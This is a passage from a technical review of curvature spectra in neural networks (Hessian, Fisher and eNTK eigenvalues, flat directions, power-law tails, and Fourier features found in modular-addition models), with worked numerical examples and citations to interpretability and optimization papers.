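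Real structure shows up as a spike outside the bulk, but only if it is strong enough. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, give the threshold for a matrix of correlations between inputs and target outputs. This matrix is not a Hessian, though similar thresholds exist for averages of gradient outer products. If there are k inputs, k outputs and N examples, and the outputs have noise of standard deviation σ, the noise in the matrix has amplitude

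T = σ√(k/N)

Noise alone fills the range from 0 to 2T with singular values, the counterpart of eigenvalues for such a matrix. A feature of strength η stands out only if η is greater than T. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is then 1 − T²/η². For 1,000 inputs and outputs, with η and σ both equal to 1, the results are:

| Examples | Top of the noise bulk | Angle between estimated and true direction |
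|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 90° |
| 4,000 | 1.0 | 30° |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 6° |

With 1,000 examples, the leading direction contains no information about the feature, but Ersoy and colleagues point out that another method might still find it. A missing spike is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

### When eigenvectors recover features

Suppose noise is negligible and a model has two features. On examples with the first feature, the gradient is a unit vector u. On examples with the second, it is a unit vector v, at 60 degrees to u. If the features have frequencies p and 1 − p, the average outer product is

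p uu' + (1 − p) vv'

At equal frequency, its eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of u and v. The sum lies 30 degrees from each feature and the difference 60 degrees from each, so neither eigenvector recovers a feature. Unequal frequencies help one feature much more than the other:

| Frequencies | Eigenvalues | First eigenvector to common feature | Second eigenvector to rare feature |
|---|---|---|---|
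| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 30° | 60° |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.93 and 0.07 | 3° | 33° |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.3° | 30° |

The first eigenvector tilts toward the common feature. The second must be perpendicular to the first, so it is always at least 30 degrees from the rare feature, however unequal the frequencies are.

Perpendicular gradients remove this obstacle, but if the two features are also equally common, their eigenvalues are equal and the eigenvectors are again arbitrary. Recovering features reliably therefore requires nearly perpendicular gradients and clearly different strengths, where strength is frequency times squared gradient length. A model with many thousands of features probably has many of similar strength.

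Researchers can avoid these conditions by not using eigenvectors. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) look for directions such that each example's gradient is a combination of only a few of them. In the two-feature example, every gradient lies along u or v, so allowing one direction per gradient picks out u and v however often each feature occurs. Their method recovered all five features of a toy network that represented them in two hidden dimensions. Each feature had its own weights in that network, so the gradients barely overlapped. They also report nearly perfect recovery in toy models whose mechanisms share weights.

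### Flat directions from symmetry

Many weight changes leave a network's function unchanged. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it has no effect on the output, so each neuron contributes one flat direction. Attention heads contribute far more. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that only the product of a head's value and output matrices affects the result. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse therefore changes nothing, which gives a 64-dimensional head 64², or 4,096, flat directions. Swapping two neurons also preserves the function, but it creates no flat direction because it jumps between distant weights.

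Each of these freedoms leaves the output unchanged, so it gives the Fisher matrix a zero eigenvalue, but it may not give the Hessian one. In the earlier example with loss ½(w₁w₂)² and both weights equal to 1, the Hessian had an eigenvalue of −1 along (1, −1), where the Gauss-Newton matrix had 0. The loss is constant along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, but a straight step in that direction leaves the curve and reduces the product. Ersoy and colleagues state the general rule that symmetry guarantees a zero Hessian eigenvalue only where the slope of the loss is zero.

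### Flat directions from unused capacity

Bushnaq and colleagues identify three further sources of flatness, which depend on the data:

- Activations may never vary in some direction. The weights that read from it are then free, which gives one flat direction for each output of the layer.
- The final output may not respond to some direction in a layer's output. The weights that write to it then have zero curvature.
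- ReLU neurons may switch on and off together. A group of s such neurons acts as a linear map and can have up to s² flat directions, including the s ordinary rescalings.

K-FAC can represent the first two, because a zero eigenvalue in the activation or gradient matrix gives zero curvature to every weight component built from its eigenvector. It misses synchronized neurons and the rescaling symmetries, which require coordinated changes to two weight matrices. The flat end of a K-FAC spectrum therefore mainly reflects unused inputs and outputs, and leaves out much of the network's exact redundancy.

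A small dataset also forces eigenvalues to zero. Each example in a ten-class problem adds at most nine to the rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix G. One of Papyan's image models had 28 million weights and 50,000 training images. Its G therefore had at most 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 98% of the directions in weight space were exactly flat on the training set.

Directions that are flat on one dataset may matter on another. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, tends to empty the directions that the training data never use. A one-weight model shows how strong this effect could be. If the data favor the value w* with curvature κ, and the penalty is ½βw², the best weight is

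w = κw* / (κ + β)

When κ is a ninth of β, only a tenth of w* remains. Given enough training, weight decay should therefore erase most of the content in directions whose curvature is much smaller than β. The directions where Merullo and colleagues look for memorized text are probably flat compared with the sharpest ones, but not completely unused.

Bauer and colleagues found nearly flat directions that redundancy does not explain, and attribute them partly to the problem a system has to solve. In their model of a retina, the parameters are the positions of 1,141 receptors. The eigenvectors are waves of displacement across the retina, and the eigenvalues fall roughly with the square of the wavelength. A spectrum like this declines smoothly, so researchers have to choose where to separate sharp directions from flat ones.

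### How learning a feature adds curvature

Ersoy and colleagues connect flat directions to learning. Their smallest model has four weights and the output

w₁w₂x₁ + w₃w₄x₂

The two products, w₁w₂ and w₃w₄, should equal 1.2 and 0.8, and each counts as a feature. The team adds these requirements to the loss one at a time. With neither requirement, the loss is flat in all four directions. Requiring w₁w₂ = 1.2 creates one curved direction, along which w₁w₂ changes, and requiring w₃w₄ = 0.8 creates a second. The two remaining flat directions rescale the weights within each pair without changing its product. If the weights in each pair are equal, the curvatures are 2.4 and 1.6, so the stronger feature has the higher curvature.

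If the model already satisfies a new requirement with gradient u, the Hessian gains the term uu'. An independent requirement therefore adds exactly one positive eigenvalue. It can also rotate the existing eigenvectors unless u is perpendicular to the earlier gradients, as in the two-feature example.

One learned feature can create many sharp directions, so the number of sharp directions is not a count of features. In a linear network with one hidden layer, d learned features, k inputs and k outputs, the Fisher matrix has rank d(2k − d). With ten inputs and ten outputs, the first feature creates 19 curved directions and the second adds 17. Each feature adds more than one direction because the model can also tilt it toward other inputs and outputs.

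The Hessian and the Fisher matrix also differ for features the model has not learned. When w₁ and w₂ are both zero, a small change to either one leaves the output unchanged, so the Fisher curvature is zero. The Hessian has eigenvalues of 1.2 and −1.2 there, because changing both weights together would reduce the error. A weight penalty also gives the rescaling directions curvature, though moving along them still doesn't change the output. Large Hessian eigenvalues can therefore come from unlearned features or from the penalty. Ersoy and colleagues prove their results only for linear networks and leave the corresponding experiment in nonlinear networks to future work.

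### What a second derivative cannot distinguish

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with redundant parameters, raises a different objection. A zero second derivative can mean that a weight is completely free, or only that the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic. The theory distinguishes these cases by volume. It asks how fast the region of nearby weights with almost minimal loss shrinks as the tolerance ε falls. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient λ by the rule that this volume is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. For one weight near zero:

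| Loss | Second derivative | Weights with loss below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 1/4 |
| Constant | 0 | All | 0 |

When every direction is either quadratic or free, λ is half the rank of the Hessian. Otherwise, half the rank is only a lower bound. For the loss ½(w₁w₂)² with both weights at zero, the Hessian is all zeros, as it would be if both directions were free. Moving either weight alone leaves the loss unchanged, but moving both raises it, and λ is 1/2.

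Lau and colleagues estimate λ by adding noise to the weights during short training runs that stay close to the original model, then measuring the average rise in loss. The estimate is that rise multiplied by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. In an image classifier, higher learning rates and smaller batches produced lower λ and better test accuracy.

Bushnaq and colleagues see three problems with using λ to interpret real networks. Two sets of weights can have the same loss but compute different functions, trained models are rarely at an exact minimum, and the definition takes ε to zero, so it counts only exact freedom. They propose measuring how much the outputs differ from the original model's and keeping ε at a chosen size. They call twice the resulting coefficient the effective parameter count. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*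 (2025) also measures volume by the change in outputs, so that it can study models far from a minimum.

The choice of ε can change λ. Bushnaq and colleagues use the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c is 0.1, the quadratic term dominates for steps below 0.1 and λ is 1/2. For much larger steps, the quartic term dominates and λ is 1/4. The change occurs at a loss of about c⁴, although the paper gives c^(1/4). The same example shows that editing weights in a flat direction can raise the loss far more than the second derivative predicts. For a step of 1, the predicted rise is 0.01 and the actual rise is 1.01.

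The coefficient cannot replace a spectrum for locating structure, because it is a single number and identifies no directions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tries to identify them by searching for weight directions that can be removed on some inputs but not others. This dependence on the input also suggests how to reconcile two views of flat directions. Bushnaq and colleagues regard them as clutter that hides a network's real computation, while Merullo and colleagues look in them for memorized text. Both can be right, because a direction that only a handful of inputs use can look almost as flat, in an average over all the data, as clutter that no input uses.

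### Rescaling and the choice of coordinates

Networks that compute the same function can have different Hessian eigenvalues. Suppose a network has output w₁w₂x, where x² averages 1, and is trained with squared-error loss and a target product of 1. Wherever w₁w₂ = 1, the network outputs x, and the Hessian has one zero eigenvalue and one equal to w₁² + w₂². The nonzero eigenvalue is 2 when both weights are 1, and 100.01 when they are 10 and 0.1. Its eigenvector also changes, from an equal mixture of the two weights to almost purely w₂.

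Dinh and colleagues used rescalings of this kind in 2017 to argue that flatness cannot explain why some networks generalize well. Papyan responds that they considered only the largest eigenvalue and the trace, not the gap between the outliers and the bulk. But rescaling can change gaps and rankings too. In the four-weight model, the first feature has curvature 2.4 and the second 1.6. Multiplying w₃ by 3 and dividing w₄ by 3 raises the second to 7.3, so the weaker feature now has the higher curvature.

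The Fisher matrix measures changes in output, and its results are consistent once the coordinates are fixed. As Ho and colleagues note, its underlying measure of distance between probability distributions does not depend on how a model is parameterized. In the one-product example, the matrix gives the same value, ½Δ², in both networks for a step along the sharp direction that changes the product by a small amount Δ. That step has length 0.71Δ with weights of 1 and 1, but only 0.1Δ with weights of 10 and 0.1, so the second network has the larger eigenvalue.

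This reply justifies using the Fisher matrix, but not ranking its eigenvectors, because the ranking depends on how step length is measured. Training makes some coordinates more natural than others. For instance, weight decay favors equal weights in each pair because they give the smallest w₁² + w₂² for a given product. A ranking computed in the model's original coordinates may therefore be meaningful, but researchers should test it by rescaling neurons without changing the function, recomputing the spectrum, and checking whether the same mechanisms still appear at the sharp and flat ends.

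## Surveys of spectra in trained networks

Measured spectra have a few large eigenvalues and an enormous number close to zero. Image classifiers usually have about as many large eigenvalues as classes. In a small language model, the number of large eigenvalues is about the vocabulary size, and the corresponding directions lie mostly in the unembedding matrix. Surveys like these show how sharp a network's directions are and which weights they involve, but they cannot show what the directions do.

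### Image classifiers

In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to compute every eigenvalue exactly. In one experiment, they drew points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters in a 100-dimensional space and trained a network with two hidden layers of 30 units to identify each point's cluster. The number of eigenvalues above a visible gap in the spectrum equaled the number of clusters.

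The team then varied the network and the training. Larger networks trained on the same 1,000 images of digits had a larger bulk near zero but similar outliers. Training with larger batches made the outliers bigger but didn't change their number. Sagun and colleagues conclude that the bulk depends on the architecture and the outliers on the data, although the batch-size result means that the outliers' size also depends on the training method. Most eigenvalues were near zero even in an untrained network, so flatness alone is not a sign of learning.

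These networks had only a few thousand weights. Papyan and, separately, Ghorbani and colleagues later used the Lanczos method to study much larger ones. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan measured VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, on several datasets and again found about as many outliers as classes. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) found the same general shape using 90 Lanczos steps. Papyan later pointed out that the plots by Sagun and colleagues contain more than one bulk, which fits the secondary bulk his theory predicts.

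Papyan also found that, in a VGG11 trained on handwritten digits, most of the main bulk came from the remainder R, not the Gauss-Newton matrix G. The eigenvalues of R were almost symmetric around zero, and their density fell as a power of their magnitude, which rules out the semicircle that Pennington and Bahri's model assumes. Because R has negative eigenvalues, its negative curvature can cancel positive curvature in G and leave a direction nearly flat in the Hessian. A survey of the Hessian is therefore a poor guide to the flat directions that K-FAC finds, since K-FAC approximates G.

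### Training inside and outside the sharp directions

If the data determine the outlier eigenvalues, a network might learn mainly by moving along their eigenvectors. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured how much of the gradient lay in the top subspace. In a problem with k classes, the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span this subspace. In three image classifiers, the share of the gradient's squared length inside it started small and soon rose close to 1. After about 100 training steps, the top subspace changed little, while the space spanned by the next k eigenvectors kept changing.

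Individual eigenvectors were less stable than the subspace and sometimes rotated quickly within it. A sharp eigenvector from one checkpoint may therefore have no counterpart in the next.

The alignment also appears in networks that learn nothing general. Gur-Ari and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing, and measured the cosine between the gradient g and Hg, which takes less computation than finding the top subspace. The cosine averaged 0.86 for a digit classifier with random labels, compared with about 0.96 for similar networks with real labels. This is weaker evidence than the direct split, because the cosine would be 1 for a gradient along any single eigenvector with positive curvature, whether sharp or flat.

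Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested whether networks can actually learn inside the top subspace. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. The team trained networks with SGD until the part of the gradient inside the top subspace had, on average, more than 95% of the full gradient's length. They then changed the updates:

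- When they kept only the part inside the top subspace, the loss stopped falling.
- When they removed that part, the loss fell as quickly as in ordinary training.

The networks still had plenty to learn at that point. An image classifier had reached only 53% training accuracy, and a small transformer 69%.

Song and colleagues explain the result by comparing the loss to a steep-sided valley whose floor slopes gently. In their two-weight example, the loss is L = (1000x² + y²)/2, the average of the losses on two training examples, L + 100xy and L − 100xy. At x = 0 and y = 1, the full gradient is (0, 1), entirely along the flat direction, y. One SGD step on the first example, with a learning rate of 0.0001, moves x to −0.01. The full gradient there is about (−10, 1), so its component along the sharp direction, x, has 99.5% of its length. But the loss is now 0.55, and returning x to zero would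 lower it only to 0.5, because the rest can be removed only by moving along y.

Sampling noise keeps pushing the weights up the valley's sides, and the gradient mostly points back down. The alignment disappeared when the team switched to gradients computed on all the data, with a small learning rate, and returned when they switched back.

A large learning rate can produce the same alignment without any noise. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. If λ exceeds 2/η, the weights overshoot the minimum by more at each step. Training often raises the largest eigenvalue to about 2/η and holds it there, which is called the edge of stability. Song and colleagues could remove the top subspace from the updates in this state too without slowing training.

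In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) separately rescaled the parts of the update inside and outside the top subspace in a transformer with two million weights. Enlarging the part inside caused spikes in the loss but had little effect on training speed. Tripling the part outside made training much faster, but tripling both made it diverge. The team used this result to build a training method that trained language models of 72 million and 134 million weights about twice as fast as AdamW, a standard variant of Adam.

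However, *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that networks trained from the start with the top subspace removed often diverged at larger learning rates. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the main finding to training in which several workers update copies of a model and periodically average them. Updates restricted to the top subspace also made the loss stall or diverge in this setting.

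All these experiments measure where a network can still improve, which may differ from where it stores what it has already learned. A direction can be sharp because many predictions depend on it, even when moving along it would not improve the network further. The experiments show that a large gradient along a direction is weak evidence that the network is learning anything there.

### A head as long as the vocabulary

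The most detailed language-model spectrum comes from the small transformer that Meterez and colleagues trained. With batches of 1 and 64 sequences, the spectrum had a distinct head that ended at around the 8,192nd eigenvalue, which matches the vocabulary size of 8,192 tokens. They measured how much of each approximate eigenvector lay in each type of weight matrix by summing its squared entries there. The head's directions lay largely in the unembedding matrix, which contains only about 5% of the weights.

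This model has more tokens than dimensions, so Papyan's account of class outliers does not straightforwardly predict a head of this length. But the unembedding matrix has a separate row of weights for each token, so it has room for at least one sharp direction per token. For the row belonging to one token, the block of G is the average over text of

p(1 − p)hh'

where p is the probability the model gives that token and h is the vector that the row multiplies. Tokens that the model rarely expects have a low average p(1 − p). If h were similar in all contexts, a token with an average of 0.01 would have 1,000 times the curvature of one with an average of 0.00001. The order of directions within the head could therefore largely reflect how common the tokens are.

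Meterez and colleagues connect the head to neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's final vectors to cluster tightly around one mean per class. They cite the head's length and location, which fit this explanation, but they do not match individual directions to tokens.

### The preconditioned Hessian

With batches of 1,024, the head of the spectrum disappeared. The team attributes this to Adam, which divides each weight's step by √ν + ε, where ν is a running average of the weight's squared gradient and ε is a tiny constant. If P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, the preconditioned Hessian is P⁻¹H. Its eigenvalues are the ones the ordinary Hessian would have if each weight were rescaled according to its divisor, and they determine whether Adam's steps are stable.

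Suppose two weights have curvatures of 100 and 1. With very small batches, gradients are mostly sampling noise, whose average square is roughly proportional to curvature. The preconditioner divides by the root-mean-square gradient, so the divisors are in the ratio 10 to 1, and so are the preconditioned curvatures. With very large batches, most of the noise averages out, and each gradient is roughly the curvature times the distance from the minimum. If the distances are similar, the divisors are in the ratio 100 to 1, and the preconditioned curvatures are about equal.

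Large-batch Adam can therefore flatten a sharp head completely if the head's directions line up with individual weights. Meterez and colleagues argue that neural collapse produces this alignment in the unembedding matrix. The head may disappear only because the units have changed, so its absence does not mean that the large-batch model has learned less about its vocabulary.

### Outliers from nearly dead neurons

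At a batch size of 1,024, the preconditioned Hessian instead had extreme positive and negative outliers in the expanding matrices of the MLP blocks. Meterez and colleagues hypothesize that the outliers come from nearly dead neurons, which stay inactive on almost all text.

The weights leading into such a neuron receive almost no gradient, so ν decays toward zero and the divisor shrinks toward ε, which the team set to 10⁻⁸. A raw curvature of 10⁻⁶ would normally be negligible, but dividing it by 10⁻⁸ gives 100. The curvature in G comes from squared gradients and shrinks with them. The remainder R can stay larger and have either sign, which may be why the extreme values appear in the Hessian.

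The team found some support for this idea in another experiment, in which they froze the divisors and continued training on the quadratic approximation of the loss. Nearly every run diverged after a single huge spike until they excluded the 1% of sequences with the largest preconditioned curvature. They linked the spikes to dead neurons and rare tokens. When a token has not appeared for a long time, the divisors for its embedding weights become tiny, so its next appearance can cause an enormous step.

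This evidence is indirect. A more direct test would be to count how often the neurons in the outlying eigenvectors activate, or to recompute the spectrum with a larger ε, which should shrink the outliers if the hypothesis is right. Until someone runs such a test, anyone looking for important features at the top of a preconditioned spectrum may instead find neurons that the model hardly uses.

### The power-law tail

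Beyond the head, the eigenvalues follow a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), where i is the eigenvalue's rank. Meterez and colleagues estimate α at about 0.96 for G and 0.65 for the Hessian. A tenfold increase in rank lowers the eigenvalue about ninefold in G and 4.5-fold in the Hessian. For G, the curves between ranks 100,000 and 10 million differed only by a constant factor across all three batch sizes, with or without preconditioning.

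When α is close to 1, each tenfold range of ranks contributes about the same total curvature. For example, the directions ranked from one million to 10 million together have about as much curvature as those ranked from 100,000 to one million. Like the spectrum of the retina model in the previous section, the tail has no gap marking where the flat directions begin.

Other networks have similar tails. Papyan's two fits to the remainder in VGG11 correspond to an α of about 0.6 and 0.8. According to Granziol and Juarev, Tang and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Hessian spectra of both image and language models follow power laws, and that these help predict how well a model generalizes. The models had fewer than a billion weights. If such different networks share a tail, its general shape probably reflects little of what any one of them has learned, although differences in the exponent might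 still be informative. A spectrum from an untrained network would help settle this, but the earliest one from Meterez and colleagues was taken 10% of the way through training.

The tail's directions were spread across layer types roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each, as random directions would be. The measurement cannot show whether individual eigenvectors are spread this way. With 168 million directions and 1,200 Lanczos steps, each Ritz vector represents 140,000 eigenvectors on average, and those in the tail blend even more. If half the eigenvectors in such a group lay entirely in attention matrices and half in MLP matrices, the blend would still appear evenly spread. Memorized text could therefore be concentrated in particular layers without this survey detecting it.

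The team also started Lanczos runs from the gradient to find where the loss could still fall. On a quadratic loss, moving to the minimum along eigenvector uᵢ lowers the loss by

(g'uᵢ)² / 2λᵢ

For the preconditioned G at the end of training, the possible improvement from each direction fell very slowly with its rank i, in proportion to i^(−0.1) or i^(−0.2). If the same rule held for the first 10 million directions, the 8,192 sharpest would account for only 0.2% to 0.3% of the possible improvement. This fits the results of Song and colleagues, in a much larger network. The head dominates the top of the spectrum, but almost all of the remaining improvement lies in directions outside the top.

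### Differences between blocks of weights

Some parts of a transformer are much sharper than others. Zhang and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhou and colleagues, found large differences between the Hessian spectra of different blocks of weights. Granziol says these differences are why optimizers such as Adam, which adapt the step size to each weight, outperform SGD. Zhou and colleagues also describe a method that gives flatter types of block a higher learning rate and leaves the sharpest types, including the normalization weights, at the base rate.

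Differences in curvature scale between matrices can dominate a ranking of directions across the whole model. Suppose one matrix has curvatures between 10 and 100, and another of the same size has curvatures between 0.1 and 1. A combined ranking places every direction in the first matrix above every direction in the second, regardless of what the two matrices do. Networks that compute the same function can also have very different curvatures in the same weights, as the rescaling examples in the previous section showed.

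Ranking directions within each matrix avoids part of this problem, because multiplying a whole matrix by a constant does not change the order of its directions. This is easy with K-FAC, since every K-FAC eigenvector belongs to a single matrix. However, a direction ranked near the top of a very flat matrix may affect the loss less than one ranked near the bottom of a sharp matrix.

### Negative eigenvalues in larger models

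Granziol and Juarev computed the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-weight model on Wikipedia text and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They take this to mean that the model has clearly not memorized the text, because the loss could still fall steeply in some directions. They suggest that this may help explain hallucination, since a model can recall only imperfectly the text it has not memorized.

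They call the plot "only indicative". They do not know what data OpenAI used for training, and they lacked the resources to repeat the measurement with different amounts of text. Repeating it would have shown how much sampling noise had widened the spectrum.

Large negative Hessian eigenvalues do not show whether a text was absent from training or the model saw it and did not memorize it. They are usually a sign of imperfect prediction, since near-perfect prediction would normally make the remainder R tiny and leave the Hessian with no large negative eigenvalues. But models memorize only a small part of their training text, so imperfect prediction is normal even for text they have seen.

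Granziol also compared the eigenvalues of the 12-billion-weight Pythia model on its training set, the Pile, and on Wikipedia text, which he describes as data the model was not trained on. The negative eigenvalues disappeared with a larger sample of the Pile. A larger sample of Wikipedia text made all the eigenvalues smaller, but large negative ones remained. However, the Pile includes a copy of English Wikipedia, so the model may have seen many of the same articles. The difference could also come from the style or formatting of the text.

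The negative eigenvalues of the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were larger in magnitude than its positive ones. On Wikipedia text, the Ritz values, which approximate the eigenvalues, ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000. Judging by their Ritz weights, the negative values represent only about 22 of the 70 billion directions. The two most negative values differ by just 1%, so one may be a ghost (a spurious copy) of the other. Granziol finds such large negative values strange in a trained model, because moving along these directions should lower the loss substantially.

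One possible reason is that the DeepSeek and OpenAI models were both trained further after they learned to predict general text, which may have moved their weights away from a minimum of the loss on ordinary text. The passages in the OpenAI test were also only 64 tokens long. With so little context, prediction errors are larger, and so is the remainder.

Li and colleagues found negative eigenvalues on training data too. They estimated the spectrum of a one-billion-weight Llama model while training it to work with low-precision weights. In the transformer layers, negative eigenvalues were about as common as positive ones. They conclude that training had slowed near a saddle point, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others.

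| Model | Text | Seen in training? | Negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | The Pile | Yes | Disappeared with a larger sample |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | Wikipedia | Probably at least in part | Stayed large |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, low-precision training | Training data | Yes | About as common as positive ones |
| DeepSeek, 70 billion weights | Wikipedia and news | Unknown | Larger in magnitude than positive ones |
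| OpenAI, 120 billion weights | Wikipedia | Unknown | Very large |

Image classifiers also had negative eigenvalues on their training data. In the networks that Sagun and colleagues studied, these were much smaller in magnitude than the positive outliers but remained after training had stalled. Negative curvature shows that a model is not at a minimum for the text being measured, but this can have several causes. A fairer test of exposure would take similar passages from a single source, include a random subset in training, and compare the spectra of the included and excluded passages.

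### Token frequency and the optimizer

None of these surveys counts the top directions that reflect token frequency. In the transformer that Meterez and colleagues studied, there could be as many as about 8,000 if nearly the whole head consists of one direction per token. Zhou and colleagues put the number of prominent eigenvalues in language models at only a few tens, so the count also depends on how large an eigenvalue must be for its direction to qualify as a top one.

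Granziol's tests on different kinds of text are consistent with a role for word statistics but do not prove it. When he fed a trained language model random data, the spectrum had no outliers. News text produced outliers, and their number grew as he used more text. Random data has no common words, but it also lacks grammar, topics and everything else a model can learn from text.

Papyan's method of subtracting class means suggests a way to estimate how many of the large-eigenvalue directions of G reflect individual tokens. Researchers could predict each token's contribution to G from its average probability and the average vector h in contexts where it is likely, subtract these contributions, and count the large eigenvalues that disappear. Using the same average vector for every token would isolate the effect of frequency.

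The optimizer can affect both which directions have the highest curvature and how high that curvature is. Meterez and colleagues found that most of their training took place within a factor of two of the edge of stability. At large batch sizes the learning rate sets this limit directly, while at small ones sampling noise also matters. In plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.01 would hold the largest eigenvalue near 200, and halving the rate would let it rise to 400. A difference in top curvature between two models may therefore reflect only their training settings. In the runs with a decaying learning rate, curvature began to grow again as the rate fell, so the result also depends on when in training the model is measured.

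Where a sharp direction lies in the network gives only a rough idea of what it does. A sharp direction in the unembedding matrix could make one common word more likely everywhere, or it could separate verbs from nouns. In a survey, either would appear as a large eigenvalue in the same matrix. To tell them apart, researchers have to move the weights along the direction and see which predictions change, or compare the direction with an independently identified feature.

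## Tests of curvature directions against known features

Researchers can test whether curvature directions are meaningful by comparing them with features identified in other ways. In small networks trained on arithmetic, groups of eigenvectors closely match known features. In a small language model, single eigenvectors partly match grammatical categories. Methods that don't require directions to be perpendicular isolate features better than eigenvectors do. In one direct comparison, two curvature measures did far worse than a simple record of which parts of a network are active on the same inputs.

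Theorists sometimes assume that curvature directions match features. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) use a toy model whose features line up with the axes of a quadratic loss to derive how the best learning rate depends on a text's complexity. They do not intend the toy model as a causal explanation of their experiments.

### Patterns over inputs and directions in weights

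Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, looks for features with the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). Here J, the matrix of output derivatives, covers a whole dataset, with one row for each output on each input and one column for each weight. The eNTK is JJ', the matrix of inner products between all pairs of rows. The entry for two inputs is large if the same weight changes affect the model's output on both. The product in the other order, J'J, is the Gauss-Newton matrix without the weighting matrix S or the averaging over examples.

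The two products have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If JJ'a = λa, then multiplying both sides by J' gives

J'J(J'a) = λ(J'a)

so J'a is an eigenvector of J'J with the same eigenvalue. For a single output, a has one entry per input and is a pattern over the data, while J'a has one entry per weight and is a direction in the weights. A small step of size ε along that direction changes the outputs by ε√λ times the pattern a.

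Suppose a model has three weights and one output, and its gradients on two inputs, which form the rows of J, are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). JJ' has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The eigenvector for 3 has equal entries for the two inputs, and the matching weight direction is (1, 2, 1)/√6. The eigenvector for 1 has opposite entries, and its weight direction is (1, 0, −1)/√2. J'J has the same two eigenvalues and a third, 0, for the direction (1, −1, 1)/√3, which changes neither output.

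A pattern over inputs is much easier to interpret than a direction with millions of entries, because researchers can compare it with labels such as "the next word is a verb". The correspondence with curvature is exact for squared-error loss, up to a constant. With cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton matrix also includes S, which gives little weight to confident predictions. A feature that makes the next token nearly certain could therefore rank high in the eNTK but low in the Fisher matrix.

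### Fourier features in modular addition

Lin first studied a network that adds two whole numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after division by 29. It has one hidden layer of 512 units, and it trained on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. Some time after it reached 100% accuracy on those pairs, its accuracy on the remaining pairs jumped from 0% to 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking.

Earlier work had shown that, to solve the task, the hidden layer of such a network computes waves such as cos(2πka/29) and cos(2πkb/29), where k is the frequency. Squaring the hidden values then produces waves in a + b and a − b. There are 14 distinct frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so each of the four families of waves (in a, b, a + b and a − b) has 28 members.

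The spectrum of the eNTK has two blocks of 56 eigenvalues, each followed by a sharp drop. To compare a block with a family of waves, Lin added up the squared inner products between their members, so a block that contains the whole family scores 28. The first block scored 27.54 with the waves in a, and the second scored 26.53 with the waves in a + b. Lin reports that the first block also contains the waves in b and that the second also contains the waves in a − b. Random vectors scored about 1.8, as expected by chance, since 56 of 841 dimensions should capture about 6.7% of any family. Networks trained with 19, 23 and 31 in place of 29 also had two blocks of the expected size.

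The first block, however, was there before training. The network receives each number as a row of zeros with a single 1, so the first-layer gradients for two pairs overlap only if the pairs share a or share b. On average, the random starting weights have the same statistics for every number, so shifting every number by the same amount barely changes the kernel. Matrices with this symmetry have waves as eigenvectors. The input format and the dataset are enough to produce the first block, much as the architecture alone produced recognizable eigenvectors in the random networks that Ho and colleagues analyzed.

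The second block is better evidence of learning because its overlap with the waves in a + b started small and rose smoothly during training, fastest around the onset of grokking.

This match shows that the second block sorts inputs by their sum, as any network that solves the task must do, but it does not show that individual eigenvectors are waves. The 28 waves in a + b together span every function of the remainder that averages to zero, because such a function has 29 values and one constraint. Eigenvectors that each singled out one remainder would therefore score just as well as waves.

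A one-layer transformer trained on the same task gives a stricter test, because it uses waves at only a few frequencies, which depend on the random seed. Lin's main run used two frequencies, so each family had four members. Lin computed a separate eNTK for each weight matrix, since the kernels differ in size by orders of magnitude and the largest would otherwise dominate. The leading groups of eigenvectors scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4 with one of the families, while random vectors scored at most 0.16. In four more runs, 22 of 24 comparisons exceeded half the maximum score. The matches were weakest in the two runs with the lowest test accuracy.

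Some of these matches can be found without computing gradients. Lin shows that, for the unembedding matrix, the eNTK for any one output is the table of inner products between the model's final activation vectors. Its eigenvectors are the same as those from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, run on those activations without subtracting their mean. In a one-layer model, the same holds for the MLP block's output matrix.

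### Grammar features in a language model

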